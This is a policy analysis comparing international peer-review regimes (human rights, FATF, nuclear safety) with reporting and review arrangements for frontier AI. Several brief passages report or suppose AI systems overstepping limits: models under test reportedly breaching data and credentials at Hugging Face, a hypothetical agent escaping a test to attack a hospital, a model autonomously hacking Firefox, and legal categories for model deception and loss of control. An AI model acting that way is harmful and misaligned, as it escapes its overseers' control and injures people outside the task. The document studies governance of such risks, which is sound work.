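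About every three years, each member must write a national report, answer written questions from the others and discuss the report at a meeting in Vienna. For the April 2026 review, reports were due by September 2025, questions by mid-December and answers by mid-March. At the meeting, the members divided into seven groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Each delegation presented its report to its group and took further questions. The group then agreed by consensus on a short review report, in which it might praise a good practice, name a challenge or suggest an improvement.

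The convention makes the debates in the country groups confidential, and journalists may attend only the opening session and part of the final one. The IAEA publishes a summary of the meeting. It also puts each national report online 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects. Only 12 reports were on its website by the time of the 2026 meeting, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), though some governments had published theirs at home.

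### The failed attempt to toughen the treaty after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Switzerland later proposed to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that safety standards for new plants would also apply to older ones. Such a rule could have forced owners to make expensive changes to reactors built decades earlier.

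The members held a special conference on the proposal in February 2015. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that the United States and Russia opposed the proposal. Some governments feared the cost of refitting old plants, and others expected trouble getting an amendment through their parliaments. According to *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, some diplomats also argued that a more punitive treaty could discourage countries already reluctant to take full part in the reviews.

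The members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. Under the declaration, they should build new plants so that an accident would not require long-term protective measures outside the site, as the German Environment Ministry's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* explains. They should also bring existing plants up to this standard as far as possible, but each government decides what is possible.

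Bloomberg quotes Hans Wanner, the head of Switzerland's nuclear regulator, ENSI, as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". But in ENSI's own announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result "a success for nuclear safety worldwide". The declaration did preserve the Swiss principles, since members have agreed to be guided by them in later reviews. At the 2026 meeting, members concluded that their national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with the declaration, but governments write those reports themselves.

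### The 2026 review meeting

By April 2026 the convention had 98 members, including the European atomic energy organisation Euratom, and 37 of them had nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or shut down. Iran, which opened a nuclear power plant at Bushehr in 2011, is not a member.

Of the 98 members, 87 came to Vienna. The share was almost the same as in 2023, when 81 of 91 took part, according to *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. Thirteen members sent no national report, and another 11, including China, sent theirs late. Eight of those that attended gave no presentation. According to the meeting's summary, so many incomplete contributions limit the review's effectiveness. The presidents of the two previous meetings had made the same complaint.

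None of the 13 countries without a report has a nuclear power plant, so reviewers lose little information about reactors when a country such as Mali or Cambodia does not report. Missing reports are a more serious problem for the human rights treaty bodies, because any government can mistreat prisoners.

Members with reactors faced detailed questioning. Governments submitted 5,481 written questions, roughly 60 for each national report, and received answers to all but 79. In the Universal Periodic Review, by contrast, most speakers have about 80 seconds each to address the state under review.

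The final assessments were gentler. The groups recorded 229 good practices or areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, an average of about two challenges and less than one suggestion for each country that gave a presentation. A state belongs to the group that reviews it, so it has a say in the wording of its own assessment. Members noticed that groups applied different standards for praise, even though they had introduced checklists to prevent this.

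Politics also entered the technical discussion. Ukraine has lost control of its Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, to Russian forces. The summary records, without naming the country, that one member could no longer fully meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government blamed Russia's presence for preventing Ukraine's regulator from doing its job. Members disagreed over how to report on the plant, and their statements went into a separate document. Peer review could record the dispute, but it did not restore Ukrainian inspectors' access to the plant.

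### Has the nuclear review made reactors safer?

There is little evidence that the nuclear safety review has made plants safer. The summary of the 2026 meeting lists what participants discussed and describes their exchanges as lively and frank, but it does not measure whether any plant became safer. The members asked for a survey on the review's effectiveness, but it will examine the review process, and participants' answers would have the same limits as Carraro's interviews on the human rights reviews.

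Counting accidents would not help much either, because severe ones are rare. Suppose the world would average one severe accident every 20 years without the reviews and one every 40 years with them. The reviews would then raise the chance of going 30 years without an accident from about 22% to about 47%. Even with an effect this large, 30 years without an accident would be only weak evidence that the reviews worked, and one accident would not show that they had failed.

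Researchers could look instead at steps that should make accidents less likely. They could check whether countries strengthened their regulators or refitted old plants sooner when other members had questioned them about it. This would be difficult because the debates are confidential, and outsiders often can't find out which weaknesses the reviewers raised. The effect of one meeting every three years would also be hard to isolate, because regulators also learn from the IAEA, plant operators' own peer reviews and accidents abroad.

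The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to separate the regulation of nuclear power effectively from its promotion. Its members had held four review meetings before the Fukushima disaster, yet Japan's nuclear regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The accident led Japan to create a more independent regulator in 2012. The reviews may have worked better elsewhere, but they failed to correct a basic fault in a rich country that had the means to fix it.

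### FATF and the nuclear convention compared

FATF's assessors are more likely than nuclear reviewers to discover that a government's account is wrong, because they visit the country and grade results separately from laws. Nuclear reviewers work mainly from what the government has written. Many are regulators who know what to ask, but they can't check the answers at the plant. In 2002, Fukushima's operator admitted that it had falsified safety records for years, after a whistleblower, not peer review, had exposed it. The IAEA does send experts to inspect plants and regulators, but only when a country invites them.

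Confidentiality may encourage nuclear regulators to admit problems that they would hide from journalists. It also gives campaigners and parliaments little to use against a government that ignores advice, and Creamer and Simmons think human rights reviews do much of their good through pressure from these groups. FATF publishes its full evaluations, and its lists are simple enough for a bank to act on without reading the evaluations. But publication gives governments more reason to hide their weaknesses from the assessors.

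Shared standards make criticism easier to compare. FATF can rate Kenya and Belgium on the same scale because assessors everywhere use the same 40 Recommendations and method. The nuclear convention's principles leave more room for judgement, even among specialists with similar training. But precise standards can also direct effort to whatever is easiest to grade, which may be one reason laws on money laundering have improved so much more than results.

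The two reviews differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much of FATF's effect comes from the threat of financial loss. Morse's study is more helpful, because listed and unlisted countries had to meet the same standards. It suggests that consequences can greatly speed up lawmaking, at least in countries that need foreign banks. A country has much less to fear if other countries cannot do without its banks and currency.

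Such countries may be more willing to keep taking part in a review that carries no penalties. In April 2026 the United States, Russia and China all took part in the nuclear review, five months after the United States had failed to appear for its human rights review. They may also have taken part because all three run many reactors and would suffer if an accident abroad turned the public against nuclear power. But the United States and Russia had also helped to keep stricter rules out of the convention in 2015, so keeping them in the review partly meant limiting what it could require of them.

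## Reporting and review that already exist for AI

A peer review needs an agreed standard, a report that governments can measure against it, and a session where they question one another. The human rights reviews and the nuclear convention combine these in one procedure, but in AI they are mostly separate. Developers publish safety reports that no foreign government formally examines. Most governments attend a UN meeting on AI, but they don't report on their own conduct there. A European treaty would require its members to report, though it was apparently not yet in force in mid-2026.

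### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, together with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), governments meet for up to two days a year to share experience and discuss cooperation. Companies, researchers and campaign groups also take part. The Dialogue does not review individual countries or require governments to report what they have done.

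The resolution also keeps both bodies out of military AI. (The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, still used the opening of the first session to renew a call for controls on autonomous weapons.)

The panel looks more like a treaty body. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Unlike a treaty body, which examines one government at a time, the panel summarises existing research in a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

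*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, from July 2026. According to the report, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. The panel also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Reviewers could use such a report as background, but someone would still have to identify which governments were failing to act on it.

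The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* that they included more than 60 ministers. Turnout was high for a new forum, though attending involved little more than making a statement.

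The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, then wrote a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Countries differ widely in computing power, data and skills, and closing the gaps will take investment and cooperation.
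- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These four points contain no prohibitions, and a reviewer could hardly use any of them to show that a government had fallen short. CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI* says that campaign groups had asked for the summary to include outright prohibitions, for example on social scoring and on AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse.

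Governments did not share a vocabulary for discussing AI. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, compared their statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law. Japan, Turkey, and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. However, an omission from a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, and Japan had signed a treaty on AI and human rights the year before.

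The scholars found the most common ground on access to the technology. This matches the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. In a peer review, governments would choose the questions. If they asked about their first priority, a session could easily be spent on computing power and training, leaving little time for how a country supervises dangerous models.

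The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a roadmap with a set sequence of steps to make the process more predictable. The Dialogue may have little time to develop one. The General Assembly has so far not provided for any meeting after New York, and it can decide during its 2027–28 session whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel.

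### What the United States will and won't join

The United States has rejected UN authority over AI but has not refused to discuss AI at the UN. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," a US representative said, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, adding that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. The representative also objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the scientific panel. Guterres replied, in effect, that three UN agencies and offices had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

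The United States nevertheless sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva in July 2026, four months before it missed its human rights review for the second time. Strickland spoke about economic growth, wider use of AI and the protection of liberty. Her working-level appearance did not commit the administration to anything. A peer review would require more of the United States, because other governments would question its delegation and publish recommendations.

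An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tanner and colleagues point out that nobody has explained whether the two arrangements will be connected, and that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding which models the scheme covers. A foreign reviewer could usefully press a delegation on both points.

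### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's official account, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), confirms the dialogue and the channel but calls the technology artificial intelligence.

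The announcement did not specify which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, American officials could report it at once, wait until they were sure the agent was American, or decide that an attack on one hospital was not serious enough. Without agreed criteria for reporting, the government with the most reason to hide an incident would decide whether to disclose it.

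Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a little more detail before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would share methods for testing AI and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. After the summit, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

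An exchange of testing methods could teach officials some of what participants hope to learn from peer review. It involves the two countries whose conduct matters most, and neither has to accept the authority of an international body. But no third government takes part, and neither side has promised to publish what it learns about the other, so campaigners and parliaments would have no findings to quote.

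### Britain's compact and China's new organisation

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal and creates no duties yet. If the G20 adopted it with enough detail, it could provide a standard that both the United States and China had agreed to, which the UN Dialogue lacks.

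China is setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among officials and experts, some of whom thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments. No Western country had signed, and few African ones had. The group also worried that the organisation and Pax Silica, an American-led pact on technology supply chains with 24 signatories, would push governments into two camps. If that happened, a country reviewed within its own camp would have mostly friendly reviewers.

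### A treaty that would require governments to report

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires countries that join to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed.

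This convention is the existing arrangement closest to a human rights review. Each member must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. The Conference consists of governments, so a member's peers would read its reports, rather than independent experts. The governments still have to settle the format of the reports and how to handle them. They could question each delegation in public, as in Geneva, or simply file the reports.

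Even thorough reports would leave out much of frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use, although some of the worst accidents could happen while a developer is still testing a model. For private companies, a government may apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to a change log in the Dutch Treaty Database.

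The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the last required ratification came on 10 December, the convention would take effect on 1 April. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. The Union is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

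By 15 June the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe's notice of Albania's signature (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists that signature but gives no date on which the convention took effect for the European Union, so it was probably not in force at that point. The first national reports could come as late as two years after the convention takes effect.

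### Government institutes that test models

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched a network of these institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

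Members have tested the same model in parallel and compared their results. Two competent teams can get different answers from one model if they phrase the questions differently or give it different tools. A peer review would need comparisons like these because a government's claim that it tests models means little unless others know what its tests can detect.

But the institutes examine models and one another's methods, not governments. Nobody in the network asks Japan why it let a company release a model, or recommends that Canada give its institute more power. China was not among the network's founders. At a UN summit in July 2026, a Chinese government academy launched its own initiative to pool testing resources from around the world.

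### What developers report voluntarily

Companies have accepted more reporting than governments have. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process, and the OECD has run a reporting framework for it since February 2025. A company answers a long questionnaire about topics such as how it identifies risks, protects its systems and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

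A company's report to the OECD resembles a national report in the Universal Periodic Review without the other two documents or the session. The OECD does not check whether the company's answers are true, and no government questions the company about them. In May 2026, officials updated the framework to add further sources of data and encourage companies to use the OECD's existing categories for incidents. Several AI executives joined the G7 leaders at their summit a month later, but the leaders' published texts did not mention the process.

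The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more demanding. Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu, made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how the company would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

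These promises gave outsiders a standard to judge companies by. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but took more than a month to publish detailed results of its safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promises, as TIME reported. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no institution was responsible for deciding who was right.

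### How well companies have kept their promises

Researchers have scored AI companies in at least three ways. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on eight promises made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. They wrote a detailed marking scheme for each promise and applied it to what each company had disclosed publicly. The average score was a little over half the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

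Companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could give marks only for published evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their defences secret, so a zero does not prove that a company left its models unprotected. The scores do show that the public could not tell whether most companies had kept the promise.

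Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks themselves. Twelve of the 20 companies that had signed up in Seoul had published one. The researchers used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, including whether a company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept and whether it had said which capabilities would make it pause development. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

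These marks are low partly because the standard is high. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other frameworks would still have scored only 52%. That figure also suggests how much companies could gain by imitating one another, which peer review should encourage.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on eight companies across 35 indicators and had a panel of outside experts grade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese firms got a D or a D-minus. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI that might threaten humanity's survival.

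The three studies measure different things, so their numbers are not comparable. A company might disclose a lot about a weak framework, or little about good internal practice. On the ladder of outcomes, publishing a framework is implementation, and following it when a valuable model is ready for release would be compliance. The researchers mostly worked from outside the companies, so none of these scores can establish compliance.

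Officials and experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also complained that they could see little of how developers manage risk beyond published frameworks and model cards (the documents that describe a new model). One participant found this more alarming because OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models had recently breached internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators.

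### Reports that the law requires

Some of this reporting is now mandatory. California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

| Law | In effect from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
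| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | An office within the state's financial regulator |
| The EU's AI Act | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under an accompanying voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office |

California's law covers four kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, tampering with or theft of model weights that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If spies copied a company's best model and nobody got hurt, the company would apparently not have to report the theft. A government that relied on these reports for an international review could therefore miss an event that other countries would want to know about.

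Differences between laws would also make reports hard to compare. If one state counts an event as an incident and another does not, reviewers cannot tell whether the state with more reports has worse developers or a wider definition. Officials in California and New York have coordinated their definitions for this reason. Human rights reviewers face a similar problem when one country keeps better records of police violence than another.

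The EU's AI Act goes furthest in checking what companies report. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), a small sum for a large developer. The EU has postponed part of the Act by 16 months, but the delay applies to AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, not to the rules for the most capable models.

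Companies owe all these duties to their regulators. In a peer review, the regulator's government would also tell other governments what it had learned and done. That might not be simple even for a willing government. California, for example, will publish only combined, anonymous information about incidents.

### Proposals for stronger review

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than license companies or inspect every model. Its members would agree on minimum standards, and the organisation would check whether each government had adopted and could enforce them at home. Trager and colleagues based the proposal partly on FATF and the UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation.

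Their certification plan has penalties that the human rights reviews lack. Participating states would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling those jurisdictions the chips and other inputs that AI developers need. Suppose Norvia, the invented country with one frontier developer, had a good law but no officials able to test a model. The Universal Periodic Review would result in a recommendation to hire some, but under certification Norvia could lose its export markets until it hired them.

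Governments already worry about losing access to AI. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they could keep using American models. Their concern supports the idea that certification would influence countries that buy AI, though it would influence the United States much less, since the United States has most of the computing power.

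In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which companies could keep training large models unless compulsory audits found the risk unacceptable. The audits would provide the verification that peer review lacks. But a government would be giving foreign officials a say over its most valuable companies, which the United States has said it will not do.

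*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) makes a third proposal, which needs no treaty. It suggests that an outside reviewer should check whether a company follows its own safety framework. If a company has promised to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, the reviewer could ask for the test records and compare their dates with the model's release date. The paper sets out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who does the review, what the reviewer may see and how much the public learns.

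Such a review would fill the gap that the scoring studies leave, because the reviewer could see internal evidence. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that it would cost money, could damage a company's reputation and might expose secrets to more people. It would also test a company only against its own promises, so a firm with a vague framework would pass more easily than a firm with a strict one. Governments could correct for that by comparing the frameworks, and the results would give them better evidence for a peer review than a company's own claims.

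UN members could also use the existing Universal Periodic Review. It covers all of a state's human rights obligations, so a reviewer may recommend that Norvia stop its police from using facial recognition at protests, or give people a way to challenge automated decisions about their benefits. A recommendation to test frontier models before release would fit less naturally. The reviewer could appeal to the right to life, but none of the texts the review relies on explains what an adequate test would be, and the state's delegation would probably come from the foreign and justice ministries.

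## Which findings carry over to frontier AI

People who propose rules for AI often choose the precedent that fits their worry. Those who fear an arms race borrow from nuclear institutions, and those troubled by uncertainty want a scientific panel like the climate change panel. Julia Morse, who studied FATF's lists, discussed the value and limits of such borrowing in *Back to the future?*, a University of Oxford lecture.

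In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) prefers finance to nuclear weapons as a model for AI oversight. Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group and has since founded an AI company, points out that private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas states built nuclear weapons at identifiable facilities. But banking supervisors know roughly what a suspicious payment looks like, while nobody has an equally reliable test for a dangerous AI model.

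The table sets the four reviews beside a possible review of frontier AI.

| Review | Who holds the evidence | Agreed standard | Cost of a bad result | Best evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Periodic Review | Officials, victims, campaign groups | Human rights law | Embarrassment | A few more amnesties and prosecutions, no less torture |
| Treaty bodies | Officials, victims, campaign groups | One treaty each | Embarrassment | Less abuse after repeated reviews, though willing states may explain it |
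| FATF | Banks and regulators, whom assessors visit | 40 Recommendations | Slower payments, lost investment | Much faster lawmaking, weak results in practice |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Plant operators and regulators | Broad principles | None | Very little either way |
| Frontier AI | A few companies | None yet | None yet | None yet |

### Laws change more easily than practice

In human rights and in banking, governments passed laws more readily than they changed what police officers and banks did. The same thing is already starting to happen with AI rules. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found 23 provisions that set up safety institutes, testing toolkits or reporting cycles without imposing any mechanism on anyone.

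AI will plausibly be different because regulators have so few companies to watch. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capabilities. Every model that set a record on it between September 2024 and August 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. An official with real authority over three companies could change practice at the frontier faster than a banking supervisor could change hundreds of banks.

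But that official would need to see what the companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers have little information about how developers test their models and watch for new risks, and that no standardised external audits exist. Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy. Some secrecy also protects the public, since a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would be dangerous. A government needs to see the tests to tell whether its law is working, so this finding probably carries over in full.

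### Reviewing without a common standard

FATF's assessors have a shared standard, but AI developers don't use the same terms in the same way. In the safety frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, a "high" risk rating leads OpenAI to require safeguards, Meta to withhold the model from release, and Microsoft to order further review and mitigations. Reviewers would therefore learn very little from a government's truthful report that none of its developers had released a "high" risk model without safeguards.

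People who want strict rules also disagree about how much training computation a model should use before the rules apply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* collects proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Tests of the models themselves are also inconclusive. The same review cites the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may also be harmless. For example, a model might answer biology questions well but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers to provide positive evidence of safety, which is a higher bar than the absence of a bad test result.

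The Universal Periodic Review and the nuclear convention have both relied on broad principles for years. Wagman would start an AI review similarly, with shared commitments on the risks that nearly everyone recognises, and would judge governments by results. Wagman expects that detailed technical rules would be out of date within months.

A review of AI therefore doesn't have to wait for a technical standard. But until one exists, FATF's success in changing laws is a poor guide to what the review could achieve. Reviewers could ask whether a government checks its developers, but they couldn't say with much confidence whether the models are safe.

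### Rivals, friends and exposed neighbours

No government gains an advantage when another tortures its prisoners, but a country that restrains its AI companies may lose ground to one that doesn't. Wagman calls this a textbook collective action failure, in which no government can credibly restrain its own companies unless China, or any other major AI power, makes a comparable commitment.

Some people see this as an argument for review. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explicitly argues that monitoring would reassure states that others are not cheating. That is true of monitoring by inspectors, but a peer review that relies on each government's own account offers much weaker reassurance, because a cheating government would write much the same report as a compliant one.

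Terman and Voeten's findings on friends and rivals should also apply to frontier AI, and more strongly. The United States and China have the strongest motive to find fault with each other's oversight and the least reason to take each other's advice. The United States would be more likely to listen to its allies, but many of them depend on American models and may not want to annoy their supplier.

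Allies do have one reason to speak up about AI that they lack in human rights, which is that AI can harm people far from where it was built. When France kept quiet about torture in Tunisia, French citizens were in no danger from the Tunisian police. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, for about $1,000 each and without human help. A criminal in one country could use a model from a second country to rob people in a third, whose government would then have good reason to ask how the developer had tested the model.

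Members of the nuclear convention are exposed to their neighbours' accidents, and they question one another in detail. But they write gentle conclusions and have turned down a binding rule on older reactors. Similar exposure to AI accidents may well lead governments to ask one another better questions, but it is unlikely to make powerful governments accept stricter duties.

Another hopeful finding carries over less well to frontier AI because some harm could be irreversible. Creamer and Simmons found a clear link between review and less torture only after several rounds. Such slow improvement is valuable when the same abuse continues for years, but much less so when the damage happens all at once. A developer cannot recall copies of a model it has released for download, so a good recommendation at the next review would come too late for that model.

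### Who could ignore the review

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A threat to withhold computing power, the nearest equivalent to FATF's lists, would therefore put pressure on nearly every country except the United States, the country that matters most.

Market pressure would have some effect even on the United States, because American companies want customers abroad. If several large markets refused to buy from developers that had not allowed outside testing, the companies might ask for testing themselves, much as Filipino banks and money-transfer firms pressed their government to satisfy the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). But those markets would have to do without some of the best models in the meantime.

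The American absence from the Universal Periodic Review is more worrying for AI than for human rights. When the United States skipped its review, governments could still examine almost every other country's police and prisons, but an AI review without the United States would miss most frontier AI. The United States did attend the nuclear review, which suggests that it may accept a technical review that cannot bind it.

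Reporting fatigue is a smaller danger for AI and nuclear reviews than for human rights reviews. An AI review needs long reports only from the few governments with frontier developers, and could ask the rest for a short account of how they buy and use AI.

The evidence on backlash probably also carries over. It is fairly reassuring, since researchers have found defiance in particular cases but no general pattern. Advice from a rival to slow down might be the exception. If China recommended that the United States pause training its largest models, an American president could easily present the idea as a trick.

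### Could domestic groups play the same part?

Human rights reviews seem to do much of their good through people inside the country, and Lane considers the Universal Periodic Review a possible catalyst for them. Whether anyone could play this part in AI depends on whether they have the evidence, interest and freedom to do so.

Evidence is the hardest thing to obtain. A prisoner can tell a lawyer what the guards did, but when a company's test of an unreleased model gives a dangerous result, outsiders learn of it only if an employee reveals it. Once a model is released, outsiders can test it themselves, as Epoch did with GLM 5.3, and compare the company's conduct with its published promises. A shadow report on AI could therefore cover released models well but contain almost nothing about unreleased ones.

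Interest should be less of a problem, because concern about AI is high and reaches well beyond specialists. Wagman reports that in May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical to AI and called for the technology to be disarmed, with a co-founder of Anthropic beside him at the Vatican. The Catholic Church has members in nearly every country and long experience of addressing governments, which few AI campaign groups can match. But general worry does not amount to pressure on a particular regulator. Women's groups in Argentina could name the law they wanted, whereas a voter who fears AI may have no view on whether the state should be able to demand a developer's test records.

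The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, differ in how freely people can criticise their government. Americans can campaign, sue and publish, and state legislatures have already responded to some of their demands. Chinese groups have far less room to do this. Domestic pressure might therefore add something to a review in the United States, if the federal government took part in one, and very little in China. American officials would quickly point out this imbalance.

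Government testing institutes could fill part of the gap. Like a national human rights institution, an institute could send reviewers its own account if the law protected its independence and let it publish. Its staff would understand the models better than most campaigners do, but it would depend on the government for its budget.

### One hundred recommendations

Suppose reviewers give Norvia, the invented country with one frontier developer, 100 recommendations about AI, with the same mix of types as in the third cycle of the Universal Periodic Review. In about 37 of them, the reviewers would ask for specific action, such as making the developer hand over its test records. Norvia would accept about 19 of these 37 at the third-cycle acceptance rate of 52%.

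Norvia also accepts about 32 of the 37 recommendations that ask for general action, such as "strengthen oversight", and 19 of the 20 that ask it to continue what it is doing. A few others bring the total to roughly 75. Norvia's minister can announce that the country has accepted three-quarters of its recommendations, but only about 19 of those accepted commit the government to a step that a reviewer could easily check.

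We can only guess what would happen after that. At the overall rates from the two first-cycle counts, 48% and 68%, Norvia would act on between nine and 13 of the 19 accepted recommendations. UPR Info's first-cycle rate for specific recommendations alone was 35%, which would give seven. But that figure includes recommendations that governments had refused, so the accepted ones presumably did better. All three rates count partial steps as action.

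Norvia would then still have to make its developer comply, a step that most human rights recommendations don't involve. The counts also include what governments would have done anyway, so the number of changes the review caused cannot be calculated from the 19 promises.

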